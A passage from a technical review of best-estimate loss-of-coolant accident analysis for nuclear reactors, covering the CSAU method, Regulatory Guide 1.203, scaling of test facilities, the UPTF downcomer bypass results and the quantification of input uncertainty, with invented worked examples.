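| Steam binding | Reflood | Liquid flow, evaporation, droplets picked up and dropped by the steam |
| Bypass of emergency water | Refill | Bypass flow |
| Non-condensable gas | Not tied to one phase | Amount of gas |

The paper is inconsistent about bypass, which its diagram assigns to refill and its text to reflood. Refill fits the physics better.

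Many later panels also rated how well each phenomenon was understood. If a phenomenon is important and poorly understood, the analyst needs new experiments or a wide uncertainty range, but poor understanding of an unimportant one does little harm. In 1974, downcomer bypass would have been rated highly important but poorly understood.

The ranking determines how much effort each phenomenon receives in the rest of the analysis. The NRC expects a relatively accurate model and a detailed comparison with experiments for each important phenomenon, but tolerates larger errors in the models of the less important ones.

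### Freezing the code and documenting it

In step 4 the analyst picks one version of the code and uses it, unchanged, for all later work. The demonstration used Version 14.3 of TRAC-PF1/MOD1, a system code from Los Alamos National Laboratory. Without this freeze, an analyst could measure one version's accuracy against experiments, correct the code, and then run the plant calculation on a version whose accuracy nobody had measured. The NRC warns that even small changes can alter seemingly unrelated results, so an applicant who mixes versions has to justify each case.

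Freezing the code also makes it harder to tune. Adjusting RELAP4 until it predicted the early rewetting in LOFT was a reasonable way to look for the cause of its failure. But if an analyst adjusts the code separately for each experiment, the agreement is little evidence of how well the code will predict a plant accident, where there are no measurements to adjust it to. For the same reason, reviewers check that the analyst used the same code options for the experiments as for the plant.

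A drawback of keeping the code version fixed is that known errors stay in it until the analysis is finished. Boyack and colleagues found that TRAC's implementation of one heat-transfer formula was not conservative. They kept that version and added an allowance to the final temperature to account for the error.

Step 5 is to assemble the documents a reviewer needs. Besides user manuals and reports of earlier comparisons with experiments, CSAU called for a new kind of document that gives the source of every closure relation, the data it is based on, its accuracy, and whether it applies at the scale and conditions of a plant. Under the NRC's standard, a qualified engineer should be able to understand the documentation without asking the people who wrote the code.

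The user manual can also reduce the differences between users' results. It should specify which options are acceptable for a licensing calculation. Either the program should stop with an error message when a required input is missing or out of range, or an independent reviewer should check the input. Regulators may still have questions even when the documentation is good. The NRC sent Framatome 139 formal questions about its method in 2002, according to Carlson, and approved the method the following April.

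### Deciding whether the code is applicable

Step 6 compares the capabilities needed to model the ranked phenomena with the code's documented capabilities. It covers the code's basic equations, closure relations and numerical methods, and a code can fail on any of them.

The basic equations, called field equations, are the balances of mass, momentum and energy. Their derivation is rigorous, but developers simplify them to save computing time, and a simplification may remove the process that matters. The NRC gives the example of a one-dimensional model of pipe flow, which cannot show cold water lying under hot water in a horizontal pipe, however good its formulas are.

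A closure relation usually has a narrower range of validity than the equations it completes. A code that calculates heat transfer only from the temperature difference between a surface and the fluid, as in the cladding equation given earlier, will be inaccurate where thermal radiation is significant. The reviewer therefore compares the range of each relation with the full range of conditions in the accident. Regulatory Guide 1.157 lists many acceptable models, but the NRC accepts them "in a generic sense only", so a listed model may not suit a particular plant and accident.

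Numerical methods can introduce errors of their own. The code solves its equations approximately, cell by cell, and the approximation may gain or lose mass even though the equations conserve it. This could change the calculated amount of water remaining in a reactor.

If the comparison reveals a gap, the analyst can either improve the code, freeze the new version and repeat the affected work, or restrict the method to accidents in which the missing process does not matter. Boyack and colleagues instead estimated, outside the code, a limit for the missing effect and added it to the result as a separate bias.

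TRAC could track free nitrogen, the gas that pressurizes the accumulators, as it entered the circuit behind the emergency water, but it had no model for nitrogen dissolved in the water. The analysts therefore used a bounding calculation to set an allowance of 10 °C on the peak temperatures during reflood. The allowance reintroduces some conservatism into a best-estimate analysis, but only for this one effect. It is listed separately in the final account, so a reviewer can see how much it contributes to the result, and a better model could later remove it.

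The demonstration also exposed a limit of step 6. After reading TRAC's documents, Boyack and colleagues confirmed that the code could simulate the key processes. They still had to add separate biases for steam binding and bypass, both among the six top-ranked phenomena. TRAC did not adequately model how steam carries water out of the core, and its bypass formulas did not properly represent the effect of scale. Because a code can include a model for every phenomenon in the table and still model some of them badly, CSAU goes on to experiments.

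### Regulatory Guide 1.203

CSAU starts from an existing code, whereas Regulatory Guide 1.203 (December 2005) starts with the development of the evaluation model and covers transients and accidents in general. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1120 and Standard Review Plan Section 15.0.2* (2002) traces the work on the guide to concerns from the NRC's report on lessons from the Maine Yankee plant and from the committee's own review of the AP600, a design that relies on passive safety systems.

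The guide's Evaluation Model Development and Assessment Process has twenty steps in four elements. Steps 1 to 4 define the task and lead to the ranking table, much as in CSAU. Steps 5 to 12 assemble the experimental data and build the evaluation model. Steps 13 to 20 assess the model and separate two questions that CSAU's sixth step treats together.

The analyst assesses the models individually and then together. For each model, the analyst establishes its origin and whether it applies to the process in question, then runs calculations to measure its accuracy. To assess the models together, the analyst follows the NRC's list of steps, determining whether the field equations and numerical methods can represent the important processes and whether the overall model can simulate the plant's components. The analyst then runs calculations to test how the systems interact, looks for distortions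 caused by scale, and determines the biases and uncertainties of the whole model. A formal decision on the model's adequacy follows.

This structure makes it harder to present a good overall result as proof that every part is right. It also treats the test data, like the code, as a separate element. The companion instructions for reviewers add a quality assurance programme and peer reviews at key steps that include people who had no part in developing the model.

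During the drafting, companies worried about the burden, especially for small changes to approved methods. The NRC responded with a graded approach, in which the amount of work depends on how new the model is, how complex the accident is, how conservative the model is, and how much the plant or its operation has changed. An applicant who replaces one heat-transfer formula may need to repeat only the tests that the formula affects, plus some others to check that nothing else has changed. Replacing a model that treats steam and water as a mixture with one that treats them as two separate fluids calls for an extensive review.

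An applicant who claims the benefit of conservatism has to quantify it for the model as a whole. A pessimistic heat-transfer formula is not enough, because another part of the model may be optimistic.

The NRC's *Regulatory Guide* (2006), the notice announcing the guide, states that models approved earlier remain acceptable without revision. Developers of new designs have used it. NuScale Power's *Loss-of-Coolant Accident Evaluation Model* (2020), for a small reactor, follows the guide's four elements. For other accidents, NuScale took the graded approach. According to the NRC, the company drew up a separate ranking table and concentrated on the highly ranked phenomena that its loss-of-coolant work had not already covered.

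### If the ranking is wrong

A process that the panel leaves out receives no uncertainty range, so it adds nothing to the calculated uncertainty, whatever its effect in the plant. How much this matters depends on the size and kind of the effect. If errors are independent and their effects on the temperature simply add, the total standard deviation is

σ = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²)

Suppose that the processes in the analysis give the cladding temperature a standard deviation of 60 °C. Omitting one process that contributes 10 °C matters little, since including it would raise the total only to 61 °C, so screening usually makes sense. Thirty such processes would raise it to 81 °C, so a panel that dismisses many small effects one by one can still underestimate the uncertainty. Omitting a process that always makes the cladding 60 °C hotter is worse, because the whole range of results should then be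 60 °C higher, and more careful work on the other processes cannot reveal the error.

A broad heading in the table can also make an omission hard to notice. For example, some later methods represented fuel conductivity but not its decline as the fuel ages.

The published lists for large breaks suggest that different groups select different phenomena. Carlson names twelve that Framatome treated statistically. They include decay heat, oxidation, condensation in the cold leg, pressure in the reactor building and heat from the vessel walls, none of which is listed separately among the six from the 1988 demonstration. The flow of steam and water through the pumps is among those six but not on Framatome's list.

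This is weak evidence of disagreement between panels. Framatome used a different code and covered more plants, and it could have treated a phenomenon as important without varying it statistically. "Important" is also ambiguous. Decay heat has a large effect on the cladding temperature, but Framatome varied it by only 6% either way, so a panel could reasonably rank it high for its effect or low for its uncertainty. A proper test would have two panels independently rank the phenomena in the same accident, using the same definition of importance.

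*Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification using Bayesian Network* (2020) criticises CSAU and the process in Regulatory Guide 1.203 for a different reason, arguing that they treat subjective evidence implicitly and that the validation therefore lacks transparency. It argues for a framework that explicitly treats the assessment of a model's credibility as a decision. The criticism is partly fair. CSAU tells analysts to justify and document the ranking, but a written reason for a score does not show how much the final verdict depends on that score. Making the judgements explicit would not make them correct, but it would help a reviewer find the doubtful ones.

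The NRC acknowledges that early rankings can be subjective and wants panels to revise them as experiments and calculations come in. The most direct check is a sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst varies one quantity over its plausible range, keeps the others fixed, and sees how much the peak temperature changes. If a phenomenon ranked low changes it by 100 °C, the ranking was too low. NRC reviewers may run such calculations themselves to confirm a high ranking or check whether the applicant ranked something too low.

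But a sensitivity analysis can vary only what the code contains. Changing TRAC's inputs would not have shown the effect of dissolved nitrogen, because TRAC had no model for it. Experts can identify processes that the code lacks, and analysts can use calculations to correct the experts' judgments about the processes it includes. These two checks are not fully independent, because expert panels compile their lists partly from earlier code simulations and may overlook processes that the codes also omit.

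A process that both have missed can still show up in an integral test, as the early rewetting did in LOFT. Boyack and colleagues used results from such facilities partly to check whether the uncertainty they calculated for the full-size plant had a plausible size and trend.

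## Testing the code against experiments and allowing for scale

Steps 7 to 10 of CSAU determine how much the frozen code's results differ from measurements and how that difference changes from a small test facility to a plant.

### Choosing the tests

In step 7 the analyst draws up an assessment matrix, a table that matches each highly ranked phenomenon with the tests used to check how well the code calculates it. Boyack and colleagues also included tests for any code weakness found in step 6. If no suitable test exists for an important phenomenon, the analyst needs a new experiment or a bounding allowance.

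The matrix needs both kinds of test. In a separate-effects test, the experimenters control what flows into one component and can surround it with instruments, sometimes at full size, but the rest of the plant cannot react to what happens there. An integral test includes those reactions, at the price of a much smaller volume and fewer measurements of each process. CSAU therefore uses separate-effects tests to judge individual models and the effect of size, and integral tests to judge the code's overall accuracy. These are some of the facilities that analysts used for large breaks:

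| Facility | Size relative to a plant | Type of test |
|---|---|---|
| Creare downcomer models | 1/15 and 1/5 in length | Separate-effects |
| Battelle Columbus downcomer model | 2/15 in length | Separate-effects |
| Upper Plenum Test Facility (UPTF) | Full size, no heated core | Mainly separate-effects |
| Cylindrical Core Test Facility (CCTF) | 1/21 in volume, full height | Integral |
| LOFT | About 1/50 in volume | Integral |

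The fractions are not all comparable. A full-height vessel with 1/21 of the volume has about 1/4.6 of the diameter, so CCTF was roughly as wide as Creare's larger model.

Measurements from operating plants have no problem of scale. But according to the *OECD/NEA/CSNI state-of-the-art report on scaling* (Mascari, D'Auria and colleagues, 2023), plants have few of the necessary instruments, and owners often keep the details confidential.

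### Using the same cells for the tests and the plant

In step 8 the analyst divides the plant into cells, and must use the same division when calculating the tests, because the error found in a test depends on both the code and the cells. With large cells, for example, the code may spread a narrow stream of cold water over a wide region and so calculate too much condensation. If the analyst then used smaller cells for the plant, the error measured in the tests would no longer apply.

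Boyack and colleagues chose their cells based on past experience, the phenomena and design features the cells had to represent, and the wish to finish the calculations in a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost. If the code reproduces the tests badly, the analyst may revise the cells and repeat the comparison.

"The same cells" has to mean the same number and arrangement of cells, because the facilities differ in size. With eight cells around the downcomer, each cell in a one-fifth-scale model is a fifth as wide as in the plant. Part of the error may therefore change with size even when the analyst follows the rule exactly.

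### Separating code error from measurement error

In step 9 the analyst runs the frozen code on each test and splits the differences between calculation and measurement into a bias, which is their average, and a deviation, which is their scatter around that average. Some of the scatter comes from the instruments. If the two kinds of error are independent, then

σ_difference² = σ_code² + σ_measurement²

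If the differences have a standard deviation of 50 °C and thermocouple error accounts for 30 °C, the code's share is 40 °C, because 50² − 30² = 40². An analyst who skips the subtraction attributes the whole 50 °C to the code, which is cautious. When the instrument error is nearly as large as the scatter, the code's share depends heavily on how well the analyst knows the instrument error.

Systematic measurement errors do not average out, so the analyst has to correct each one before using comparisons between the code and experiments to set ranges for the uncertain inputs. In LOFT, for example, the thermocouples lowered the first temperature peak, and an analyst who did not know this would have mistaken the effect for a bias in the code.

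Compensating errors are harder to find. Suppose excess break flow raises a code's calculated peak temperature by 50 °C and excess cooling lowers it by 50 °C, so the code matches a test. If the break-flow error shrinks to 20 °C in the plant and the cooling error does not change, the calculated plant temperature will be 30 °C too low.

Separate-effects tests are the main protection against errors that cancel each other, because they check break flow and heat transfer one at a time. In an integral test, the analyst can compare several quantities, such as pressure, water level and cladding temperature, since errors that cancel in one are less likely to cancel in all of them. Comparing tests of different sizes also helps when the errors in break flow and heat transfer change differently with size.

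### Why a small facility cannot reproduce every process

Scaling is the choice of a facility's dimensions and operating conditions so that the important processes develop as they would in the plant. How much a process matters depends on how fast it acts compared with how fast the system as a whole changes. A dimensionless group expresses this comparison as a ratio:

Π = rate of the process / response rate of the system

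A flow Q through a component holding a volume V of water replaces the contents in a time V/Q, so the response rate is Q/V. If heating would take 500 seconds to boil the contents away and the flow replaces them in 50 seconds, Π is 50/500, or 0.1. Two systems of different size behave alike if all their Π groups are equal and they start from equivalent conditions.

The most common method is power-to-volume scaling, which reduces power, flow and volume by the same factor and usually keeps the full height. Mascari and colleagues list Semiscale, LOFT and most other integral facilities among its applications. In an invented example, the facility has a hundredth of the plant's volume and the same height, so its diameter is a tenth of the plant's. The hot walls release 20 kilowatts per square metre, and boiling away a cubic metre of water takes about 2 gigajoules.

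| Quantity | Plant | Facility |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 10 m | 10 m |
| Diameter | 4 m | 0.4 m |
| Volume | 126 m³ | 1.26 m³ |
| Water flow | 2.5 m³/s | 0.025 m³/s |
| Time to replace the contents | 50 s | 50 s |
| Heat from the core | 100 MW | 1 MW |
| Heat from the walls | 2.5 MW | 0.25 MW |
| Π for core heat | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Π for wall heat | 0.0005 | 0.005 |

The group for core heat is the same in the facility and the plant, so the core boils water at the right relative speed and events happen at the same times as in the plant. The group for wall heat is ten times too large in the facility, because the wall area fell by a factor of 10 while the volume fell by a factor of 100. The walls supply 25% as much heat as the core in the facility, compared with 2.5% in the plant. Later in the accident, when the walls have cooled, the facility loses too much heat to its surroundings because its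 wall area is too large for its volume. Designers compensate for part of this with insulation, heating coils or a modified power curve.

The flow pattern also changes. Steam rises through the facility at the same speed as in the plant, because its flow rate and the cross-section are both 100 times smaller. Steam moving sideways travels at a tenth of the plant's speed, because the area it passes through (width times height) is only 10 times smaller.

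A designer could avoid that by shrinking every length equally. But if lengths are cut to a tenth and fluid speeds stay the same, events take a tenth of the time, and gravity would have to be ten times stronger to keep its relative effect. This is a serious fault in a loss-of-coolant test, because gravity drives the water down the downcomer. Each scaling method preserves some processes and distorts others, so the designer has to decide which matter most.

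### Zuber's hierarchical two-tiered scaling

Novak Zuber of the NRC, one of the group that wrote CSAU, devised a systematic way to make that decision. It has four stages:

1. **Decompose the system.** The analyst divides the plant into components such as the downcomer, then into the water and steam within each, then into the shapes these take, such as a film on the wall or a cloud of droplets. The last level contains the processes that act on each of them.
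2. **Identify the scales.** For every part, the analyst works out the share of the volume it occupies, the area through which it exchanges mass, heat or momentum, and the rate of each exchange.
3. **Analyse from the top down.** The analyst writes the balance equations for a whole component, converts every term to a dimensionless group, and ranks the processes by the size of their groups.
4. **Analyse from the bottom up.** For the highest-ranked processes, the analyst studies the local physics in detail, for example the conditions under which rising steam stops falling water, to obtain the scaling rule for that process.

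The two tiers are the third and fourth stages. The third starts from a balance such as

V · dψ/dt = Q · (ψ_in − ψ) + Σ jᵢ · Aᵢ

where ψ is the amount of mass, energy or momentum per unit volume, jᵢ is the rate at which process i transfers it through each square metre, and Aᵢ is the area. Dividing by Q · ψ₀, where ψ₀ is a reference value of ψ, gives each process the group

Πᵢ = jᵢ · Aᵢ / (Q · ψ₀)

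The wall heat in the invented plant is 20 kW/m² times 126 m², or 2.5 MW. Multiplying the flow of 2.5 m³/s by 2 GJ/m³ gives 5,000 MW. Dividing the first result by the second gives the 0.0005 in the table.

The scaling distortion of a process is the relative difference between its groups in the plant and in the facility:

D = (Π_plant − Π_facility) / Π_plant

The distortion is zero for core heat. For wall heat it is (0.0005 − 0.005)/0.0005 = −9, so wall heat is ten times too strong in the facility. Designers can often tolerate a large distortion in a minor process, but they have to check that the process is still minor in the facility. Wall heat is not minor there, because it is a quarter of the core's heat.

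*Scaling analysis for the OSU AP600 test facility (APEX)* describes the first use of Zuber's method to design an integral facility, at Oregon State University. *Scaling of thermohydraulic systems* presents 29 groups and uses them to rank processes by priority and select a test matrix. Because this ranking does not depend on votes, it can partly check the expert panel's ranking.

According to Mascari and colleagues, specialists still disagree about how much distortion is acceptable. Less is acceptable when an analyst uses the data to estimate uncertainty than when the analyst uses them only to help validate a code. D also applies to one moment, whereas the effects of a distortion build up during a test. It cannot be converted directly into degrees of cladding temperature.

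An analyst normally has to run a system code to estimate the effect in degrees, but system codes are what the tests are supposed to check. Lim, in *Establishment and assessment of code scaling capability*, used models from the RELAP5 code to corroborate the scaling of PUMA-E, a Purdue University facility that represents a boiling water reactor. Such a calculation can reveal gross distortions, but a faulty closure relation could affect both the plant and facility calculations and so go unnoticed.

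### What the small downcomer tests predicted

Downcomer bypass is the best-documented case of a full-size test correcting a scaling estimate. To find out how much steam it takes to hold up the emergency water, researchers at Creare and Battelle blew steam up through small model downcomers while injecting water at the top. Rothe (1979) reviewed the small-scale findings for the NRC in *Technical Summary Attachment to ECC Bypass RIL*.

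To apply the results to a plant, analysts had to choose between two dimensionless steam speeds:

j* = j · √[ρ_s / (g · L · (ρ_w − ρ_s))]

K* = j · √ρ_s / [g · σ · (ρ_w − ρ_s)]^¼

Here j is the steam's volume flow divided by the flow area, ρ_s and ρ_w are the densities of steam and water, g is gravitational acceleration, σ is surface tension, and L, which appears only in j*, is a length that represents the size of the downcomer. If bypass depends on j*, the steam speed needed to hold up the water rises with the square root of the size, so steam in a plant must flow about 2.2 times as fast as in a one-fifth-scale model. If bypass depends on K*, the same speed is enough at any size, so more water bypasses the core in the plant than if it depends on j*.

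Creare's saturated-water tests, in a report published by the NRC, supported using j* to scale between small vessels. An NRC evaluation of the small-scale data still recommended K*, the more pessimistic choice, for scaling up to full size. Tests in small models alone could not settle which was right at full size.

### What the Upper Plenum Test Facility found

Germany, Japan and the United States studied the question together in the 2D/3D programme, named after the two- and three-dimensional flows it investigated. It lasted about 15 years and cost about $500 million. In a foreword reproduced in *Reactor Safety Issues Resolved by the 2D/3D Program* (Damerell and Simons, 1993), three of its founders call it the largest research programme ever conducted in reactor safety. The partners considered building a single full-size facility with a heated core but found it too expensive and technically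 impractical. Instead, Japan built two facilities with heated cores at about 1/20 scale, CCTF and the Slab Core Test Facility, and Germany built UPTF. The United States supplied advanced instruments and the TRAC code, which was meant to connect the results.

UPTF was a full-size model of the vessel and four loops of a 1,300-megawatt reactor. Steam injected from outside replaced the heated core. In the tests most relevant to bypass, the experimenters injected water into the three unbroken cold legs while steam rose through the downcomer and left through the broken cold leg.

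Water entering the ring from the cold leg next to the break mostly went straight out, while water from the two cold legs farther away mostly fell to the lower plenum. Damerell and Simons report a Siemens analysis in which, at steam flows between 100 and 320 kilograms per second, nearly all the water from the two distant legs reached the lower plenum and none from the near leg did. At higher steam flows, only part of the water from the distant legs reached it, and at lower flows, some from the near leg did too.

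*Emergency Core Coolant Bypass in a PWR*, a July 1990 memorandum by Beckjord, the NRC's head of research, compares these results with the earlier estimates. For the conditions of one UPTF test series, the one-fifth-scale formula based on K* would have predicted no delivery, and the formula based on j* would have predicted about 10% of the delivery observed. Neither formula represented the difference between the near and distant legs. Damerell and Simons conclude that j* may be the better basis for scaling.

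Despite its full height, CCTF had also shown no discernible differences between its loops. Its lower plenum began to fill only when the pressure had dropped to about 0.2–0.3 megapascals, whereas in UPTF filling began at about 0.8 megapascals, well before blowdown ended. LOFT tended to agree with UPTF, though it was smaller in volume than CCTF, so the largest of the small facilities was not necessarily the best guide.

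In a simulated accident at UPTF, about 90% of the injected water reached the lower plenum once delivery had begun. According to Beckjord, the lower plenum is full about five seconds after blowdown ends, while Damerell and Simons find it essentially full when blowdown ends. In both accounts, refill overlaps with blowdown. Damerell and Simons estimate that this overlap starts reflood about 10 seconds earlier, with the cladding about 100 °C cooler at that point, than in a calculation where refill waits for blowdown to end. The tests thus confirmed that the Appendix K requirement to discard all the water injected during the bypass period is very pessimistic.

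Full-size tests also revealed an error in the other direction. During reflood, steam crossed the top of the downcomer faster than in smaller facilities and so carried more water out of the break. This is the effect of sideways speed in the invented example above. This loss of water, together with boiling on the hot walls, lowered the water level in the downcomer by up to a metre, leaving less weight of water to push the flow into the core. Earlier safety analyses had usually assumed a full downcomer. Damerell and Simons estimate that this made the calculated cladding temperature about 15 °C too low, and Beckjord estimates about 13 °C.

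### How the code's estimate changed

TRAC MOD1, the version used in the CSAU demonstration, calculated too much water reaching the lower plenum in small facilities and too little at full size. In one UPTF run, 47% of the injected water reached the lower plenum. MOD1 calculated 24%, and a later version, MOD2, calculated about 47%.

An error that changes sign with size is particularly dangerous in validation. At some intermediate size, MOD1's error would have been close to zero, and a test there would have made the bypass model look sound. Boyack and colleagues could detect the trend because the Brookhaven laboratory had compared the code with tests at several sizes, including UPTF.

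MOD2's agreement with the test is good evidence that a code can represent the uneven flow, but it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction because the analysts ran the calculation after the test. The comparison also has to include where the water went, because a code could calculate the 47% total delivery correctly while spreading the delivered water evenly among the three legs. Damerell and Simons report that MOD2 also reproduced the uneven pattern, but only when the analyst divided the downcomer into eight sectors around the ring instead of four.

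### The effect of the user

That condition is a small example of the user effect, the variation in results between people who apply the same code to the same problem. Two competent analysts could have run an unmodified MOD2 on the same UPTF test, one with four sectors and one with eight, and reached different conclusions about bypass. Glaeser observed that users' results differed in every International Standard Problem, so such differences are normal. Multi-team benchmarks have since measured how large they can be.

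The user effect makes it unsound in licensing to take a code's accuracy from its developers' comparisons with experiments and apply it to a plant calculation made by someone else. Those comparisons test the developers' choice of cells and options as well as the code, and an uncertainty range obtained with one set of choices does not cover results obtained with another.

NRC reviewers limit the effect of user choices on results mainly by restricting those choices, through the requirements already described for manuals, input checks and consistent code options. These requirements make results more repeatable, but users who consistently apply a badly chosen option will repeat the same error, so the options still have to be justified by comparison with tests.

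### Where no full-scale test exists

UPTF settled the bypass question for reactors like the one it copied, and Beckjord's memorandum states that no question about bypass remained unresolved. Other plants require some inference. Damerell and Simons name three relevant differences:

- Cold legs in some plants are spaced more widely than in UPTF, which may help the water from the leg nearest the break.
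- Some vessels have a cylindrical steel shield in the downcomer, which narrows the passage and raises the steam speed by about 30%. This might hinder delivery, or the shield might separate the rising steam from the falling water and help it.
- Large US plants inject 700 to 970 kilograms per second through each cold leg, against about 500 in UPTF, and the additional cold water condenses more steam.

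Beckjord adds that a plant's downcomer walls release three to five times as much heat as UPTF's, which should slightly increase bypass at first. He expected the code to account for these differences. That is plausible for small differences from a tested design, but even the direction of the cylindrical shield's effect is uncertain.

Many other processes have no full-size test. UPTF had no heated core, so conclusions about reflood in a full-size core rest on the smaller Japanese facilities and on calculation. The usual substitute is counterpart tests, in which several facilities of different sizes simulate the same accident with matching pressures, temperatures, scaled flows and timing. *A systems approach to the scaling analysis of integral test results*, which Idaho researchers published in 1997, gives an eight-step method for relating three integral facilities to the full-size plant.

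If a result stays constant or changes smoothly with size, it is reasonable to extend the trend to the plant. Mascari and colleagues warn, however, that the trend may not hold beyond the largest facility. In their example, bypass, the flow pattern changed at larger sizes in a way that no extrapolation from small tests could have predicted. The code can also extend the trend, but only to the extent that its equations include the physics that appears at full size.

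In step 10, the analyst accounts for the remaining doubt by adding a bias if tests show that the code errs in one direction at full size. The bias shifts every calculated temperature. If the direction of the error is unknown, a wider range is more appropriate. For example, adding an independent scale error of 40 °C to an existing standard deviation of 60 °C raises the standard deviation to √(60² + 40²), or about 72 °C, without changing the mean.

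Boyack and colleagues used biases for three scale-related faults in TRAC. The values below are changes to the calculated peak temperature, in degrees Celsius.

| Fault | Blowdown peak | First reflood peak | Second reflood peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat-transfer formula | +26 | +47 | +89 |
| Steam binding | Not applicable | −5 | +59 |
| Downcomer bypass | Not applicable | −19 | −19 |

The bypass correction is negative because MOD1 predicted too little water delivery at full size and therefore too hot a core. It is also the least cautious number in the table. According to Damerell and Simons, the CSAU study estimated that MOD1 overpredicted the peak by "as much as 19 K", and the correction subtracts all 19 degrees. When a correction lowers the temperature, a cautious analyst would subtract only the smallest amount that the data support, or nothing. In the demonstration, this would have raised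 the second reflood peak by at most 19 °C, far less than the margin to the limit.

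## Putting ranges on the uncertain inputs

Comparisons with experiments show how far off the code was in particular tests. To apply that knowledge to the plant, most analysts today give each uncertain input a range of possible values and run the plant calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges. If the ranges are too narrow, the final temperature bound will be too low, even if the analyst does the later statistics carefully.

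### Which inputs vary and which stay fixed

Marrel, Iooss and Chabridon (2021), in *The ICSCREAM methodology*, studied an intermediate-size break in a French reactor with about a hundred uncertain inputs. In a typical analysis the inputs come from five sources:

| Source | Examples | Origin of the range | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure relations | Heat transfer, friction between steam and water, break flow | Experiments, expert judgement | Sampled |
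| Fuel properties | Conductivity, gap between pellet and cladding | Laboratory data, manufacturing tolerances | Sampled |
| Plant state | Power, water temperature, accumulator pressure | Instrument error, operating limits | Sampled, or fixed at an unfavourable limit |
| Boundary conditions | Temperature of injected water, pressure in the reactor building | Plant specifications, separate calculations | Sampled, or fixed at an unfavourable limit |
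| Accident scenario | Break size, time at which the pumps stop | Definition of the accident | Usually fixed at the worst value |

An analyst can sample an input when there is a sound basis for saying how likely each value is. Instrument specifications provide that basis for the reactor's power, but nothing comparable exists for the size of a break that has never happened. The analyst can instead fix such an input at its worst value, if that value is known.

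Often the analyst does not know the exact value of an input. In one case that Marrel and colleagues studied, the break size could lie anywhere between 3 and 4.2 inches, and the time at which the pumps stopped was also uncertain. They varied all the inputs together in about a thousand simulation runs and fitted a fast approximation to the results. They then used the approximation to estimate, for each break size and stopping time, the probability that the peak temperature would be in the highest tenth of its values. This identifies dangerous ranges of break size and stopping time without pairing the worst break with an extreme value of every other input.

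*How to quantify uncertainties in thermal-hydraulic simulations for nuclear safety* (Ghione, Sargentini and Damblin, 2025) also lists sources of error that are not inputs: the division into cells, the effect of scale and the user's modelling choices. Analysts handle these mainly through the consistency rules and separate allowances described earlier.

### Expert judgement and direct comparison

The easiest way to set a range is to ask an expert. Experts can give one even where there are no data, and their judgement was the main method for a long time. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Inverse Uncertainty Quantification of Physical Model Parameters*, object that such ranges are subjective and sometimes inconsistent. According to Ghione and colleagues, safety authorities often question the ranges for a code's physical models, whether those ranges come from experts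 or from statistical methods.

If a separate-effects test isolates one closure relation, the analyst can read the range directly from the errors. Ghione and colleagues at the French atomic energy commission (CEA) compared the system code CATHARE with 323 measurements of critical flow. The error averaged 1.6%, with a standard deviation of 7.5%. An analyst who needed only one multiplier for the whole flow could therefore give it a range of about ±15%.

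Direct comparison fails when several relations affect the same measurement. The critical flow in CATHARE depends on how fast the water flashes to steam and on friction at the pipe wall, and the total error does not show how much each contributes. The problem is worse during reflood, because heat transfer, friction between steam and water, and droplet size all affect the cladding temperature.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Post-BEMUSE Reflood Model Input Uncertainty Methods (PREMIUM) Benchmark* (2017) describes a compromise used by GRS, a German reactor safety organisation. GRS first sets as many ranges as possible from separate-effects tests or from single measurements that depend mainly on one relation. It then adjusts the remaining ranges until the calculated results enclose the data.

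### Inferring a parameter from measured outputs

Inverse uncertainty quantification works backwards from measured outputs to the inputs that could have produced them. Wu and colleagues start from this equation:

y_E(x) = y_M(x, θ*) + δ(x) + ε

- y_E(x) is the measurement, such as a cladding temperature, in a test with known conditions x (pressure, power, inlet flow and so on).
- y_M(x, θ*) is the code's output for the same conditions. The parameter θ is often a multiplier on a closure relation, and θ* is its true or best value.
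- δ(x) is the model discrepancy, the error that would remain even at θ*, because the code omits or simplifies some of the physics or solves its equations only approximately.
- ε is the measurement error. Analysts usually assume that it follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a known standard deviation.

The conditions x change from test to test, while θ* is supposed to stay the same. Fuel conductivity varies with temperature and age, so the analyst instead treats the coefficients in the conductivity formula as θ.

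Different combinations of θ and δ can reproduce the same measurement, so the problem has no unique solution without further assumptions.

Bayesian calibration begins with a prior distribution p(θ), which expresses what the analyst believed before seeing the data. The analyst then gives more weight to values of θ that bring the code close to the measurement. For one measurement,

p(θ | y_E) ∝ p(θ) · exp[−(y_E − y_M − δ)² / 2σ²]

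where σ² adds up the variances of the measurement error, the model discrepancy and any approximation that stands in for the code. The result is the posterior distribution of θ. Computing it typically takes more than 10,000 evaluations, so analysts usually replace the code with a fast approximation fitted to far fewer runs. They may model δ with a second fitted function of the test conditions.

CIRCE, a method from CEA, instead lets the parameter differ from test to test. It assumes that the value in test i, θᵢ, comes from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, and that the output changes linearly with the parameter:

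y_E,i − y_M,i ≈ bᵢ · (θᵢ − 1) + εᵢ

Here y_M,i is the output at the nominal value of 1, and bᵢ is the change in output per unit change in θ. The analyst supplies the differences between measurement and calculation, the slopes bᵢ and the measurement errors. CIRCE then finds the m and σ that make the observed differences most probable. Since nobody can observe the individual θᵢ, CIRCE estimates them from the current m and σ, updates m and σ from those estimates, and repeats. A logarithmic version suits multipliers, which cannot be negative. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency considers CIRCE suitable for only one to three parameters when the set of tests is small.

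The equation for CIRCE has no separate δ. Errors in the model show up as scatter in the θᵢ and so widen the range.

A third family of methods works by trial and error. The analyst guesses a range, runs the code with values from it, checks whether the results enclose the measurements, and adjusts the range if they do not. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Pisa, Kovtonyuk developed a related method that sets the limits of a range with a measure of accuracy derived from Fourier transforms.

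### A worked example with one parameter

Suppose that the only uncertain parameter is a multiplier θ on the heat-transfer coefficient. Raising it by 0.1 lowers the calculated peak cladding temperature by 20 °C, so b is −200 °C. The thermocouple error has a standard deviation of 10 °C. Four invented tests give these results:

| Test | Measured minus calculated temperature | Multiplier that removes the difference |
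|---|---|---|
| A | −54 °C | 1.27 |
| B | −34 °C | 1.17 |
| C | −6 °C | 1.03 |
| D | +14 °C | 0.93 |

The differences average −20 °C, which corresponds to a multiplier of 1.10, and their standard deviation is 26 °C. Removing the thermocouple error leaves √(26² − 10²) = 24 °C, or 0.12 in the multiplier. CIRCE would give θ a mean of 1.10 and a standard deviation of 0.12, with 95% of the distribution between 0.86 and 1.34.

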